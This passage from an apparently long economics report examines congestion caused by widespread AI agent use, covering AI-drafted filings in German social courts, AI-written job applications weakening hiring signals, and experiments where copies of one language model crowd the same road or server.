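The number of pending cases rose by 4.4%, but AI can't explain the whole increase, because the court also had 6% fewer judges and completed 8% fewer cases. The court was under strain but still working. Each judge completed only about 2% fewer cases, and suits took less time on average than in 2024, although that average may not yet reflect a growing backlog because it leaves out unfinished cases.

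The surge looks less unusual when compared with earlier years. Duisburg received 728 urgent applications about basic income support in 2025, 45% more than in 2024. But it received between 996 and 1,273 a year from 2016 to 2019, before chatbots could have written them. The court also mentions ordinary reasons for new disputes, such as a regional authority changing how it approves assistants for children in daycare. Most of the cases resulting from that change were urgent.

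Other courts and campaigners point to causes besides AI. Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026), the social courts of the state of Hesse, reported almost 20% more cases in 2025 and pointed to economic strain and the cost of living. Campaign groups quoted in Sell (2026), *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, say that urgent cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% nationally between January and July 2026 compared with a year earlier. One group complains that job centres have become much harsher. If so, more people would have gone to court even without help from a chatbot.

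Courts have no direct count that could separate these causes. People seldom disclose that they used AI, so estimates rest on what judges notice, as Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) acknowledges. In an answer published by the Bundestag (2026), the federal government said it had no concrete findings of a current rise in AI-written filings in other branches of the courts.

The increase nevertheless continued into 2026. The urgent caseload at one social court in northern Germany more than doubled within a year, according to ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026). In an interview with Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court warned that AI-assisted urgent cases could block the courts. Because judges must deal with urgent cases first, much of the delay would fall on people with non-urgent cases,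 whether or not they use AI.

### Fees and other ways to reduce demand

Governments responded explicitly to the surge in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In 14 cases they made requests harder or more costly to send. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a consultation. In the Netherlands, companies file objections to property valuations on behalf of owners, and a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of request.

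Schmitz and colleagues judge that the strain so far is moderate and that responses like these will probably stop most flooding. Officials can introduce a fee or a limit quickly, and these have worked in earlier surges. But they deter poor people and people who struggle with technology more than they deter others, whether or not their claims are good. Charging people to apply for welfare is also illegal in many places.

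Germany is weighing this trade-off. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for suits after the state's courts received filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). The states' justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications at their November 2026 meeting in Hamburg, and taz (2026) reported that a "protective fee" was possible. Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, describes the fee as still under examination.

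A fee would reduce the number of filings, but someone who paid it could still file 300 pages. A page limit would address length more directly. Schmitz and colleagues also list fines for unsuccessful applications, which are better aimed at weak claims. But a person with a strong claim may not know it is strong, and the risk of a fine could deter her too.

To avoid relying on such barriers, Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments determine before a surge which services are most exposed and which responses the law allows. They also recommend digital identity checks, which let an office limit each person's requests without charging a fee.

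### Whether the extra requests are worth answering

More requests are not a failure if the people sending them are entitled to help. Many people never claim benefits because the rules are hard to understand, the forms take too long or earlier contact with officials was humiliating. Agents can reduce each of these burdens. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems such as broken street lights, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. A city might reasonably consider many of those reports useful.

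The queue formula lets us weigh such a request against the delay it causes. One more request adds a total of x/(u − x)² days to other people's waits. A toll on a congested road charges drivers for the same kind of delay. If the office that can handle 100 requests a day receives 80, the added delay is 0.2 days, or about an hour and a half of working time. If it receives 92, the added delay is 1.44 days, or more than 11 working hours. An application that wins a disabled person years of support is worth that delay at either level. A second copy of a complaint the office has already answered probably isn't worth it at 92, and may not be at 80.

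Court results suggest that some of the extra cases have merit and others don't. About a third of the suits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, according to figures Sell quotes. In Saxony, the success rate in urgent cases that judges decided fell from 26.05% in 2024 to 24.42% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service. If those decisions had grown by 47%, the national increase in urgent applications, and every extra application had failed, the rate would have dropped to about 18%. The actual fall was much smaller, so it seems unlikely that nearly all the new applications were worthless, unless Saxony's increase was much smaller than the national one.

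However, success rates in decided cases can leave out weak claims that people withdraw. In Saxony in 2025, claimants withdrew 5,643 ordinary suits, while authorities conceded 1,403. Success rates also can't show whether AI improved anyone's chances, and Schmitz and colleagues report no evidence that it did in the German courts.

Some users may be worse off with a chatbot than without one. The judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung reports that chatbots sometimes advise people to file an urgent application before they have applied to the job centre, or fail to mention that people must register as unemployed before unemployment benefit can begin. Some claimants ignore the court's requests for documents because they leave the whole case to the chatbot. The association still considers AI useful for people who struggle to describe their situation in German, and proposes that courts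 offer their own simple, assisted online filing. Better agents could make fewer of these mistakes, which would reduce pointless filings but probably encourage more people to file.

Valid requests can also strain a budget. Some governments assume when they plan that many eligible people won't claim benefits. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit forecasts on past rates of take-up. If agents helped every eligible person claim, the government would have to spend more or reduce what each person receives, even if it could process the forms faster.

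### AI on the receiving side

Offices can use AI too, and in the queue model they need only a modest gain in speed to offset the extra requests. If an office with a capacity of 100 requests a day receives 92 instead of 80, a 15% rise, it can reply as quickly as before by raising its capacity 12%, to 112. If each request also takes 15% longer to handle, the office needs a gain of about 29%. AI tools that sort requests, find the relevant facts in long letters and draft routine replies could plausibly deliver that in some offices.

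In 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases, governments responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, which was more common than adding fees or other barriers. British planning authorities used them to analyse large numbers of public comments, and Brazil used them to detect fake medical certificates. Nearly all the tools handle a single step. Processing whole cases automatically would save more time, but many laws restrict automated decisions by government. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure whether any of these responses worked.

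Courts can use AI less freely than most offices can. Judges have to examine what each party submits, including chatbot-written text, and if an AI summary missed the one valid argument in 300 pages, someone could lose their income. A tool that checks whether cited rulings exist would be safer, because a clerk can verify its results, and it would save judges from searching for cases that were never decided.

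Faster service may also attract more requests. The comparison with roads works better here, because the office has added capacity. If doubling its capacity also doubled the number of requests, the office would be just as busy as before, but faster. An office that receives 160 requests a day and can handle 200 takes 1/(200 − 160) = 0.025 days on average to answer one, half as long as an office that receives 80 and can handle 100. Neither Duranton and Turner's estimate for highways nor the evidence on flooding shows how strongly people would respond to faster answers from an office.

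Some requests are unnecessary if the government already has the information it needs. An agency that knows a family's income and the ages of its children could pay a benefit without waiting for an application, and neither the family nor the agency would need AI to handle a form. Schmitz and colleagues list this kind of redesign as an option, but large projects can take years and often require new laws, so an office that is already overwhelmed can't rely on one.

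## Job markets and other matching markets where everyone applies with AI

With enough staff, an office can answer twice as many benefit claims, but an employer who receives twice as many applications still has one job to fill and has to work out which applicant would do it best. Economists call hiring a matching market because each side has to choose the other. University admissions and dating are also matching markets, and in all three people rely heavily on written messages to choose.

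AI agents can harm a matching market in two ways. They increase the number of messages but not the time readers have, so more messages go unread. They also let people write messages that used to take effort with almost none, so a message no longer shows that its sender is serious or able. Faster reading makes up for the extra messages but doesn't make them more informative.

### How a letter stops being a signal

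Suppose an employer has time to read 30 applications and receives 30. If AI doubles the number to 60, half go unread, and the best applicant's has a 50% chance of being among them, even if her letter is as informative as before.

A cover letter can also lose its value when the number of applications stays the same. Suppose 100 people apply for a job worth £400 to each of them. Twenty would be good at it, but the employer doesn't know which. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a good candidate £10 worth of time. It takes the others £30 worth, because they have to look up things that good candidates already know. If only the good candidates write one, and the employer picks among those 20 at random, each has a 5% chance of the job, worth £20. A weaker candidate who joined them would spend £30 on a chance worth £19, so none of them does, and the employer always hires someone good. Signals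 of this kind, which the economist Michael Spence described in 1973, work because they are harder to send for people who lack the quality the employer wants.

An AI agent now writes the letter for £1. The first weaker candidate to use one pays £1 for a chance worth £19. Once everyone uses one, the employer has 100 tailored letters and can't tell from them who is good, however carefully it reads. It picks at random, so the chance of hiring someone good falls to 20%. Each good candidate's chance of getting the job falls from 5% to 1%, and each weaker candidate's rises from zero to 1%.

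A study of applicants alone would miss most of this harm. Their average chance of getting the job stays at 1%, and together they spend £100 on letters instead of £200, an average gain of £1 each. But if a good worker is worth £500 more to the employer than a weaker one, the employer loses £400 on average, four times what the applicants save.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI can do harm even if employers can still tell who is good. In a simpler example, being recognised as good is worth £20, and each relevant detail in a letter costs a good candidate £1 and a weaker one £2. Ten details are enough to put weaker candidates off, because they would cost a weaker candidate £20, and they cost a good candidate £10. If AI cuts the costs per detail to 40p and 50p, a good candidate needs 40 details to stand out, at a total cost of £16.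 The employer learns as much as before, but each good candidate spends £6 more. A study that looked only at the quality of matches would miss this extra cost.

Vaccari's model also includes evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. If employers can collect enough of this evidence to deter weaker candidates, good candidates don't need to keep improving their letters.

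### Writing help for new jobseekers

In June and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, an online labour market offered writing software to half of 480,948 people as they registered to look for work. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the results. The software underlined errors in a résumé and suggested corrections, but couldn't write a paragraph of its own.

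Employers hired the assisted jobseekers 8% more often in their first month, at 10% higher hourly wages. The assisted group didn't send more applications, so the difference came from how employers responded. Employers rated the assisted group's work no worse than the unassisted group's and were just as likely to rehire them. Wiles and colleagues conclude that better writing mainly helped employers see the jobseekers' actual abilities. If employers had valued good writing only as a sign of ability, the software should have led them to hire people who then disappointed them.

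This result may not apply to an agent that writes the whole application. Software that corrects grammar leaves the content to the jobseeker, but an agent can also supply knowledge she lacks.

Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that their trial can't show whether assisted jobseekers took work from others. As in the 1,000-applicant lottery, a trial can find a gain even if the software creates no jobs. Assisted and unassisted newcomers also competed with established workers. The researchers expect that the assisted newcomers displaced few people, and suggest that displacing some established workers might even be welcome because newcomers find it so hard to get started. But newcomers would lose much of the advantage they get from the software if established workers used it too.

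### A cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com

Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, come closer to showing the effects of mass use. In April 2023 the company gave subscribers on its higher plans a tool that reads a job post and writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, collected 5.5 million bids for about 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They estimated the tool's effect on individuals by comparing workers whose plans included it with workers whose plans did not, before and after the launch. Access raised the chance that an employer would contact a worker by 0.43 percentage points, from about 7%. Many workers with access didn't use the tool, so the estimated effect on bids that did use it is larger,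 at 3.56 points, or about half the original rate. The statistical evidence for both figures is fairly weak, and the effect faded after two months. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Meanwhile, cover letters became less informative. Cui and colleagues measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job post. After the tool launched, the link between a close match and being contacted by the employer weakened by 51%, and the link with getting a job offer weakened by 79%, even though workers used the tool for only 17% of letters. The workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, which made good and bad writers harder to tell apart. Employers turned partly to workers' review scores, whose link with being contacted strengthened by 5%. This favors workers with a history on the site and makes it harder for newcomers to get their first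 job.

The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work did not visibly change. The tool seems to have given its users a brief advantage over other workers while the number of matches stayed about the same. Cui and colleagues call this result preliminary and warn that these employers could still rely on workers' review scores, which they might not have for school leavers applying for their first job.

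As in the lottery's late trial, any work that users of the tool took from non-users would widen the gap between the two groups. Cui and colleagues recognise this problem but treat their estimate as a lower bound, even though such losses would make it too high. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the tool's launch, so workers in both groups could already get AI-written letters by copying and pasting. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a more convenient tool to a market that already had AI.

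In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on the same site between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score how well each application addressed its job post. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as cutting her bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers with high scores had put more time into their applications and were more likely to complete the job. Once AI writing was common, employers were willing to pay much less for a high score, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

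| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Workers who applied | 92,048 | 134,431 |
| Applications per worker | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Share of applications from workers not yet hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Hiring rate per job, compared with before | 1 | 0.97 |
| Success rate per application, compared with before | 1 | 0.45 |

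Employers filled nearly the same share of jobs, but each application was less than half as likely to succeed because it had twice as many rivals. The figures don't show how much of this increase AI caused. Most of it came from a 46% rise in the number of workers, while the average worker sent only 23% more applications. Some of the new workers may have joined because AI made applying easier, and others because AI could help them with the coding itself or for reasons unrelated to AI.

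### Who gains when writing is free

Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market to isolate the effect of losing the signal. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT can't show this effect by itself, because so much else changed.

Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses how much to bid and how much effort to put into the application. That effort is easier for able workers. More effort tends to raise the application's score, which also depends partly on luck. Employers see the bid, the score and the worker's profile, and hire the applicant who seems to offer the best value, or hire nobody. The researchers fitted this model to data from before ChatGPT. From each worker's bid and effort, they inferred the ability and cost that would make those choices sensible, given how often employers hired people who made similar choices. They then simulated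 the same market as if writing took no effort, so that every application looks equally good and employers can judge ability only from profiles.

Two of their estimates largely explain the result. Profiles account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so without informative letters employers know little about whom they are hiring. Able workers also tend to have slightly higher costs, so employers who choose by price tend to get less able workers.

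| Workers | Change in their chance of getting hired |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% |
| Most able fifth, with the lowest costs | −15% |
| Most able fifth, with the highest costs | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| Least able fifth, with the lowest costs | +14% |
| Least able fifth, with the highest costs | +39% |

In the simulation, average wages fall by 5%. Workers as a group are 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time on writing. Employers come out slightly ahead because lower wages make up for less able workers. In the example of the 100 candidates the employer bore the loss, but here workers bear it because they compete so hard on price. The total benefit to both sides falls by only 1%, so the main effect is a change in who gets the work.

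This estimate of T(1), the total effect of universal use, covers only the loss of the signal. The simulated employers choose among the same number of applicants as before ChatGPT, so the result leaves out the doubling of applications. They also don't try new ways to find out who is able, such as a short test. Both omissions could change the estimate a great deal, in opposite directions.

The evidence on real matches is mixed. On Freelancer.com, the job completion rate fell by only 1% after ChatGPT, but a completed job doesn't show that the best applicant got it. Research from 2026 is more worrying. *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a summary reprinted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes experiments with AI-written letters. Niccolò Zaccaria, one of the researchers, concludes that widespread use can put less skilled candidates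 in jobs that are too demanding for them and push stronger ones into less suitable jobs. He adds that some employers and workers may benefit, but total welfare falls. Vaccari cites another 2026 paper, by Jungbauer, on how applications can improve while the allocation of talent gets worse. These findings fit Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but nobody has yet observed such a decline across a whole labour market.

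### When employers write with AI

Employers send signals too, since a long, detailed job post suggests that they have thought about the job and mean to fill it. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) tested what happens when AI writes the post.

The experiment ran on a large online labour market from 7 June to 20 July 2023. It covered 181,962 employers about to post their first job there, according to an earlier draft of the paper, Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024). A randomly chosen group could describe the job in a sentence or two and have a language model write the first draft. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. About 75% of employers accepted the offer, and most of those left the draft unchanged.

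Employers with access to AI were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing the post, but each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The increase in posts and the drop in hires per post roughly cancel out (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01), and the experiment found no increase in matches.

Part of the reason is that AI drew in employers who weren't serious. Wiles told MIT Sloan that some only wanted to see who was available. The AI drafts were also vaguer. An employer who might have asked for four years' experience with a particular programming language asked instead for an experienced go-getter. Without AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote a longer one and attracted more applicants. AI drafts were all about the same length, and those that employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants than the rest.

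The earlier draft counted 106,565 additional applications to the AI group's posts. Jobseekers spent time on these applications, but they led to no additional hires. Wiles and Horton now estimate that jobseekers lost six times as much per post as employers gained from faster writing. An evaluator who had asked only the employers would have missed this loss and recorded a popular tool that halved the work of writing a post.

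The experiment gives unusually good evidence of harm to people who don't use the tool, because the researchers followed both employers and jobseekers. The results are harder to extend to a market where every employer uses the tool. Employers with and without AI recruited from the same jobseekers, so AI-written posts may have drawn applications away from the comparison group, which would make the tool look better than it is. On the other hand, jobseekers might learn to distrust long, vague posts once most employers wrote them. The number of posts would probably increase less among experienced employers, who already publish 92% of the posts they start, than among first-time employers, who publish only about a quarter.

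### A simulated marketplace full of agents

In all of these studies, a person still decided where to apply or whether to post a job. Agents that find and contact people on their own could send far more messages. Rohit Krishnan and the economist Alex Imas simulated a market with such agents in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, published on the blog Strange Loop Canon in March 2026.

Simulated customers look for contractors for jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer cares about six qualities to different degrees. A match forms if it is good enough for both sides. Its value depends on how well the contractor's qualities fit the customer's priorities, minus the cost of searching.

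In a small market, customers got better matches by describing what they wanted to a language model in their own words than by filling in a standard form. Most of the benefit came from the model's interpretation of the text, and letting it ask follow-up questions added little. Krishnan and Imas then enlarged the market and gave a growing share of customers an agent that messages contractors for them. When every customer had one, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

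These figures depend mostly on how many requests contractors can answer. Krishnan and Imas attribute the limit to the large amount of computing power that replies take. Suppose customers used to send 100 requests and receive 48 replies. If contractors could still send 48 replies when 500 requests arrived, they would answer 9.6% of them. The simulated contractors answered only 2%, which would be ten replies, or about 80% fewer than before. The essay gives no reason for this drop. In real life, it could happen if contractors spent so long sorting through requests that they had little time left to answer them.

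If contractors had agents that could answer five times as many requests with little effort, most of the congestion would disappear. The 88% figure is therefore a warning about what can happen when only one side of a market can increase its activity, not a forecast for any real marketplace.

Krishnan and Imas recovered most of the lost welfare by adding money and an exchange where agents trade at a price. Without prices, 100 customers who each contact 100 contractors send 10,000 messages. With prices, each participant can compare an offer with the going rate, so the number of messages grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants. A price also shows how badly a customer wants the work done. But prices work best when sellers don't mind who buys, as in the essay's example of oranges. Employers and future spouses care who they match with, so a price would solve less of the problem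 for them.

### AI on the reader's side

An employer who receives 60 application letters but has time to read only 30 can use AI to sort them all. AI can't recover information that the letters no longer contain, so it would not have helped the employer with 100 equally good letters. AI interviews are more promising because they can collect new information.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real customer-service jobs. A recruiting firm randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat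 Humans at Recruiting?*. The workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. About 80% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI.

If the number of vacancies was fixed, some of the additional offers may have come at the expense of applicants in the other group. Better information is a different kind of benefit, because one employer hiring the right person doesn't stop another from doing so. Among applicants who started work, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days, which suggests that recruiters chose better. The AI agents asked more consistent questions and drew out more of the information recruiters needed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, cautions that the trial covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

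AI interviews are also limited by human attention. Recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. An employer who uses AI to interview every applicant may just move the queue to the recruiters who review the interviews.

An interview also has the advantage of taking up the applicant's time. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which a company invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Such interviews take 30 to 40 minutes, so completing one may show that an applicant really wants the job, as a carefully written letter once did. An agent that could do the interview for the applicant would remove that signal too.

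Some applicants may stay away. In a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching. Their responses depended partly on how much competition they expected. Lower participation would reduce congestion, but those who stay away may not be the ones with the weakest applications.

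AI could also help people decide which jobs to apply for. In an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton, which Krishnan and Imas describe, people wrote a few paragraphs about what they wanted from a job and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. Their own rankings became less reliable as the list grew, while a language model working from their descriptions could rank a long list as easily as a short one. The benefit was greatest in crowded markets, where people are less likely to get their first choice and their lower choices matter more.

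Krishnan and Imas also cite a theoretical result by Annie Liang about markets where people's personalities differ in very many ways. In her model, meeting just two people in person leads to a better match than searching through any number of AI representations, because the errors in those representations outweigh the benefit of a wider search.

### Fees, limits and tests

Some markets had problems with applications that took little effort to send before AI could write them. According to the literature review in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Arnosti and colleagues showed in 2021 that congestion from applications destroys welfare on matching platforms, and that limiting or redirecting applications restores it. Freelancer.com already limited bids when it introduced its cover-letter tool. Free members could send six a month, and subscribers to the cheapest plan with the tool could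 send 100. These limits probably helped keep down the number of applications per worker, but they couldn't stop more workers from joining.

A fee reduces the number of applications but may not raise the share that come from good candidates. In the example of the 100 candidates, suppose the site adds a fee of £19 to the £1 cost of an AI letter. People would apply only while their chance of the £400 job was worth at least £20, so about 20 would apply. The employer would have far less to read, but if good and weaker candidates were equally willing to pay, only about four of the 20 would be good.

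Combining the fee with a work trial would change who applies, because weaker candidates who expect to fail the trial have little reason to pay even a small fee. A fee alone can also work if it deters the right people. Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar for an AI-written job post. This might deter people who are merely curious, while employers with a real vacancy would hardly notice it.

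Another approach is to limit how many signals each candidate can send. The American Economic Association runs a service that lets candidates for academic jobs in economics signal interest to at most two universities, according to *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026). AI can't get around this limit, so a candidate who sends a signal to one university still gives up the chance to send it elsewhere. Her signals show which jobs she wants most, but not how good she would be at them.

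Employers may have to watch people work to find out who is able. In Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests and short trial contracts, such as paying someone to do the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. This would let new workers prove themselves without a long list of reviews. But an employer with 60 applicants can try out only a few, and would still need some way to choose them.

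## Agents built on the same model crowding the same option

The drivers and job applicants in the earlier sections caused congestion by making choices that were good for themselves. Agents built on the same model can also crowd one option even when each of them would do better to leave it.

Suppose a driver hears on a traffic report that the northern of two roads is clear. If she is the only one who heard it, she should go north. If everyone else heard it too and goes north, she should go south. If everyone else works that out and goes south, the northern road is clear again. No single answer is right for all the drivers, so an agent that gives every user the same answer will send most of them the wrong way. People partly avoid this problem because they disagree with one another, but copies of one language model disagree much less.

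### Telling models to differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of the problem. Two players each name something, such as a city, and win only if their answers differ. If a model gives answer i with probability qᵢ, two copies of it agree with probability q₁² + q₂² + q₃² and so on. With ten equally likely answers, that is 10%. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same message, two users who send that message will always lose. A test of one agent could not detect this, because any city is a valid answer.

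In November 2025 the researchers put 12 such questions to 16 language models and 301 people. Some were told to give any valid answer, some to match another player, and some to differ from another player. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
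| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were better than people at giving the same answer as each other and much worse at giving different ones. They often wrote in their reasoning that an obscure answer would be safer, but two copies still settled on the same one about a quarter of the time. Agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Models that reason step by step before answering did better than the rest. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy made little difference on average.

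### Fifty drivers and one warning

The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues adds congestion to this problem. Each day, 50 agents drive to work on one of two identical roads. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it. If a share s of them takes one road, the average journey in minutes is

s(20 + 80s) + (1 − s)(20 + 80(1 − s)) = 60 + 160(s − ½)²

When drivers split evenly between the two roads, the average trip takes 60 minutes, the lowest average possible. The even split is also an equilibrium, because a driver who switched roads would take 61.6 minutes. If each driver chose a road by coin toss every morning, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

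Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with extended reasoning turned off. Its prompt contained the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and a traffic message. The prompt also asked it to consider how other drivers might react. The researchers tested four messages, with ten runs of 60 days for each. The table gives the median run.

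| Daily message | Average journey | Drivers on the busier road | Drivers changing road each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 98% | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | 73% | 66% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 min | 63% | 71% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | 97% | 7% |

Without a message, the agents moved together. Early in one run, 29 agents had a slow journey and all of them switched roads, while 19 of the other 21 stayed. That put 48 agents on the same road. They then had a slow journey too, and the crowd moved back and forth for the rest of the run. Piliouras and colleagues predicted this kind of overshooting for learners that react too strongly.

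The warning produced a jam that stayed in one place. An agent that expects the others to move to the empty road has a reason to stay on the crowded one. When nearly all the agents expect this, they stay, and the empty road remains empty. The researchers classified the agents' stated reasons in one run, and 89% of those reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road.

This jam is not an equilibrium. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road and would need only 26.4 minutes. Unlike drivers caught in Braess's paradox, each of the 47 could save about 69 minutes by changing roads alone, and they had daily evidence from their own travel times that their road was slow. All ten populations were still stuck when the runs were extended to 100 days. In populations of 20, the few agents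 that reached the empty road went back to the crowded one the next day.

The price of anarchy therefore does not limit the delay here. It is 1 on these two roads, but the warned agents took 58% longer than necessary because they never reached the equilibrium.

Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average journey from 95 minutes to 86. Adding them to the tip alone raised it from 64 to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip. Reports of yesterday's times also raised the average from 61 minutes to 91 for simulated simple learning programs that favour whichever road has recently been faster, although the same reports had helped the GPT agents.

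Sending different messages to different agents shortened journeys. They averaged 63.5 minutes when 12 of the 50 agents received the warning and the other 38 received travel times, compared with 71 minutes when all 50 received travel times. About 70% of the agents that read the travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those that read the warning, so combining the two groups divided the agents almost evenly between the two roads.

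### Other models and more reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the last two messages with other models and settings. The table gives the average over five runs.

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 min | 94.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 min | 70.0 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 min | 74.7 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 min | 78.4 min |
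| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92.4 min | 89.5 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 min | 88.0 min |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 min | 83.3 min |

The warning lengthened journeys in every row but one. Claude Haiku and Gemini did badly even without the warning, because only about a quarter of their agents followed the tip. Neither favored a single road as strongly as GPT-5.4 mini did.

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini a lot after the warning, but GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, did worse with reasoning than without. Luna's agents crowded onto one road after the tip alone. In one run, 88% of the reasons they gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. They seem to have expected a rush without being warned of one, so they all avoided a road that nobody was rushing to. So a developer can't assume that a newer model or longer reasoning will fix the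 problem.

### People on the same roads

The researchers also recruited 240 people to play the game in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter journeys. Groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Choosing by coin toss would also give an average of 62.0 minutes in a group of 20. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw the travel times and 96 when they saw the tip and warning.

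Most of the people said the messages had influenced them, but some followed the tip on most days while others usually did the opposite, and they tended to keep to these habits. On average they took the less crowded road 51% of the time, so their differences probably kept the roads balanced. The instructions may explain some of the contrast with the agents, because only the agents were prompted to think about how others would react.

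Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The table includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison, although those come from separate experiments.

| Agents in a group of 20 | Group average | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | 61.8 min | – |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.3 min | 61.2 min |
| 10 | 61.9 min | 57.2 min | 66.5 min |
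| 15 | 71.0 min | 43.5 min | 80.2 min |
| 20 | 96 min | – | 96 min |

As the agents crowded onto one road, the people learned to take the other. In groups with ten agents, this kept the roads almost balanced. In groups with 15, the people took the emptier road 91% of the time, but there were too few of them to balance the traffic. Even if all five people take one road and all 15 agents take the other, the people's journey lasts 40 minutes and the agents' lasts 80.

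If we treat the agents as stand-ins for their users, the direct effect, D(p), is about zero at 25% adoption, a loss of 9 minutes at 50% and a loss of 37 minutes at 75%. The total effect, T(p), is close to zero up to 50% adoption, then a loss of 9 minutes at 75% and 34 minutes at full adoption. An early trial would find nothing wrong. Unlike in the lottery or the 4,000-driver network, a later trial would reveal the harm, because users do worse than non-users. Users who noticed this would also have a good reason to stop using the agent, which might keep adoption from reaching the level at which everyone loses.

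### Nine jobs and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents a correct fact that required no guessing, and most of them still made the same choice. Guessing about one another may therefore not be the only reason the drivers crowded one road.

In this experiment, 16 agents each have one job to finish before a deadline. In each round an agent sends its job to server A or server B, or waits. Server B can process two jobs a round. Server A is down at first, then recovers and can process six, but the status report is two rounds old and still lists it as unavailable. If a server receives too many jobs, a lottery decides which ones it processes.

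The researchers fixed the first three rounds to compare models from the same starting point, which left nine jobs and one round. The remaining agents all read a record showing that server A had just completed a job and an explanation that a recovered server stays up.

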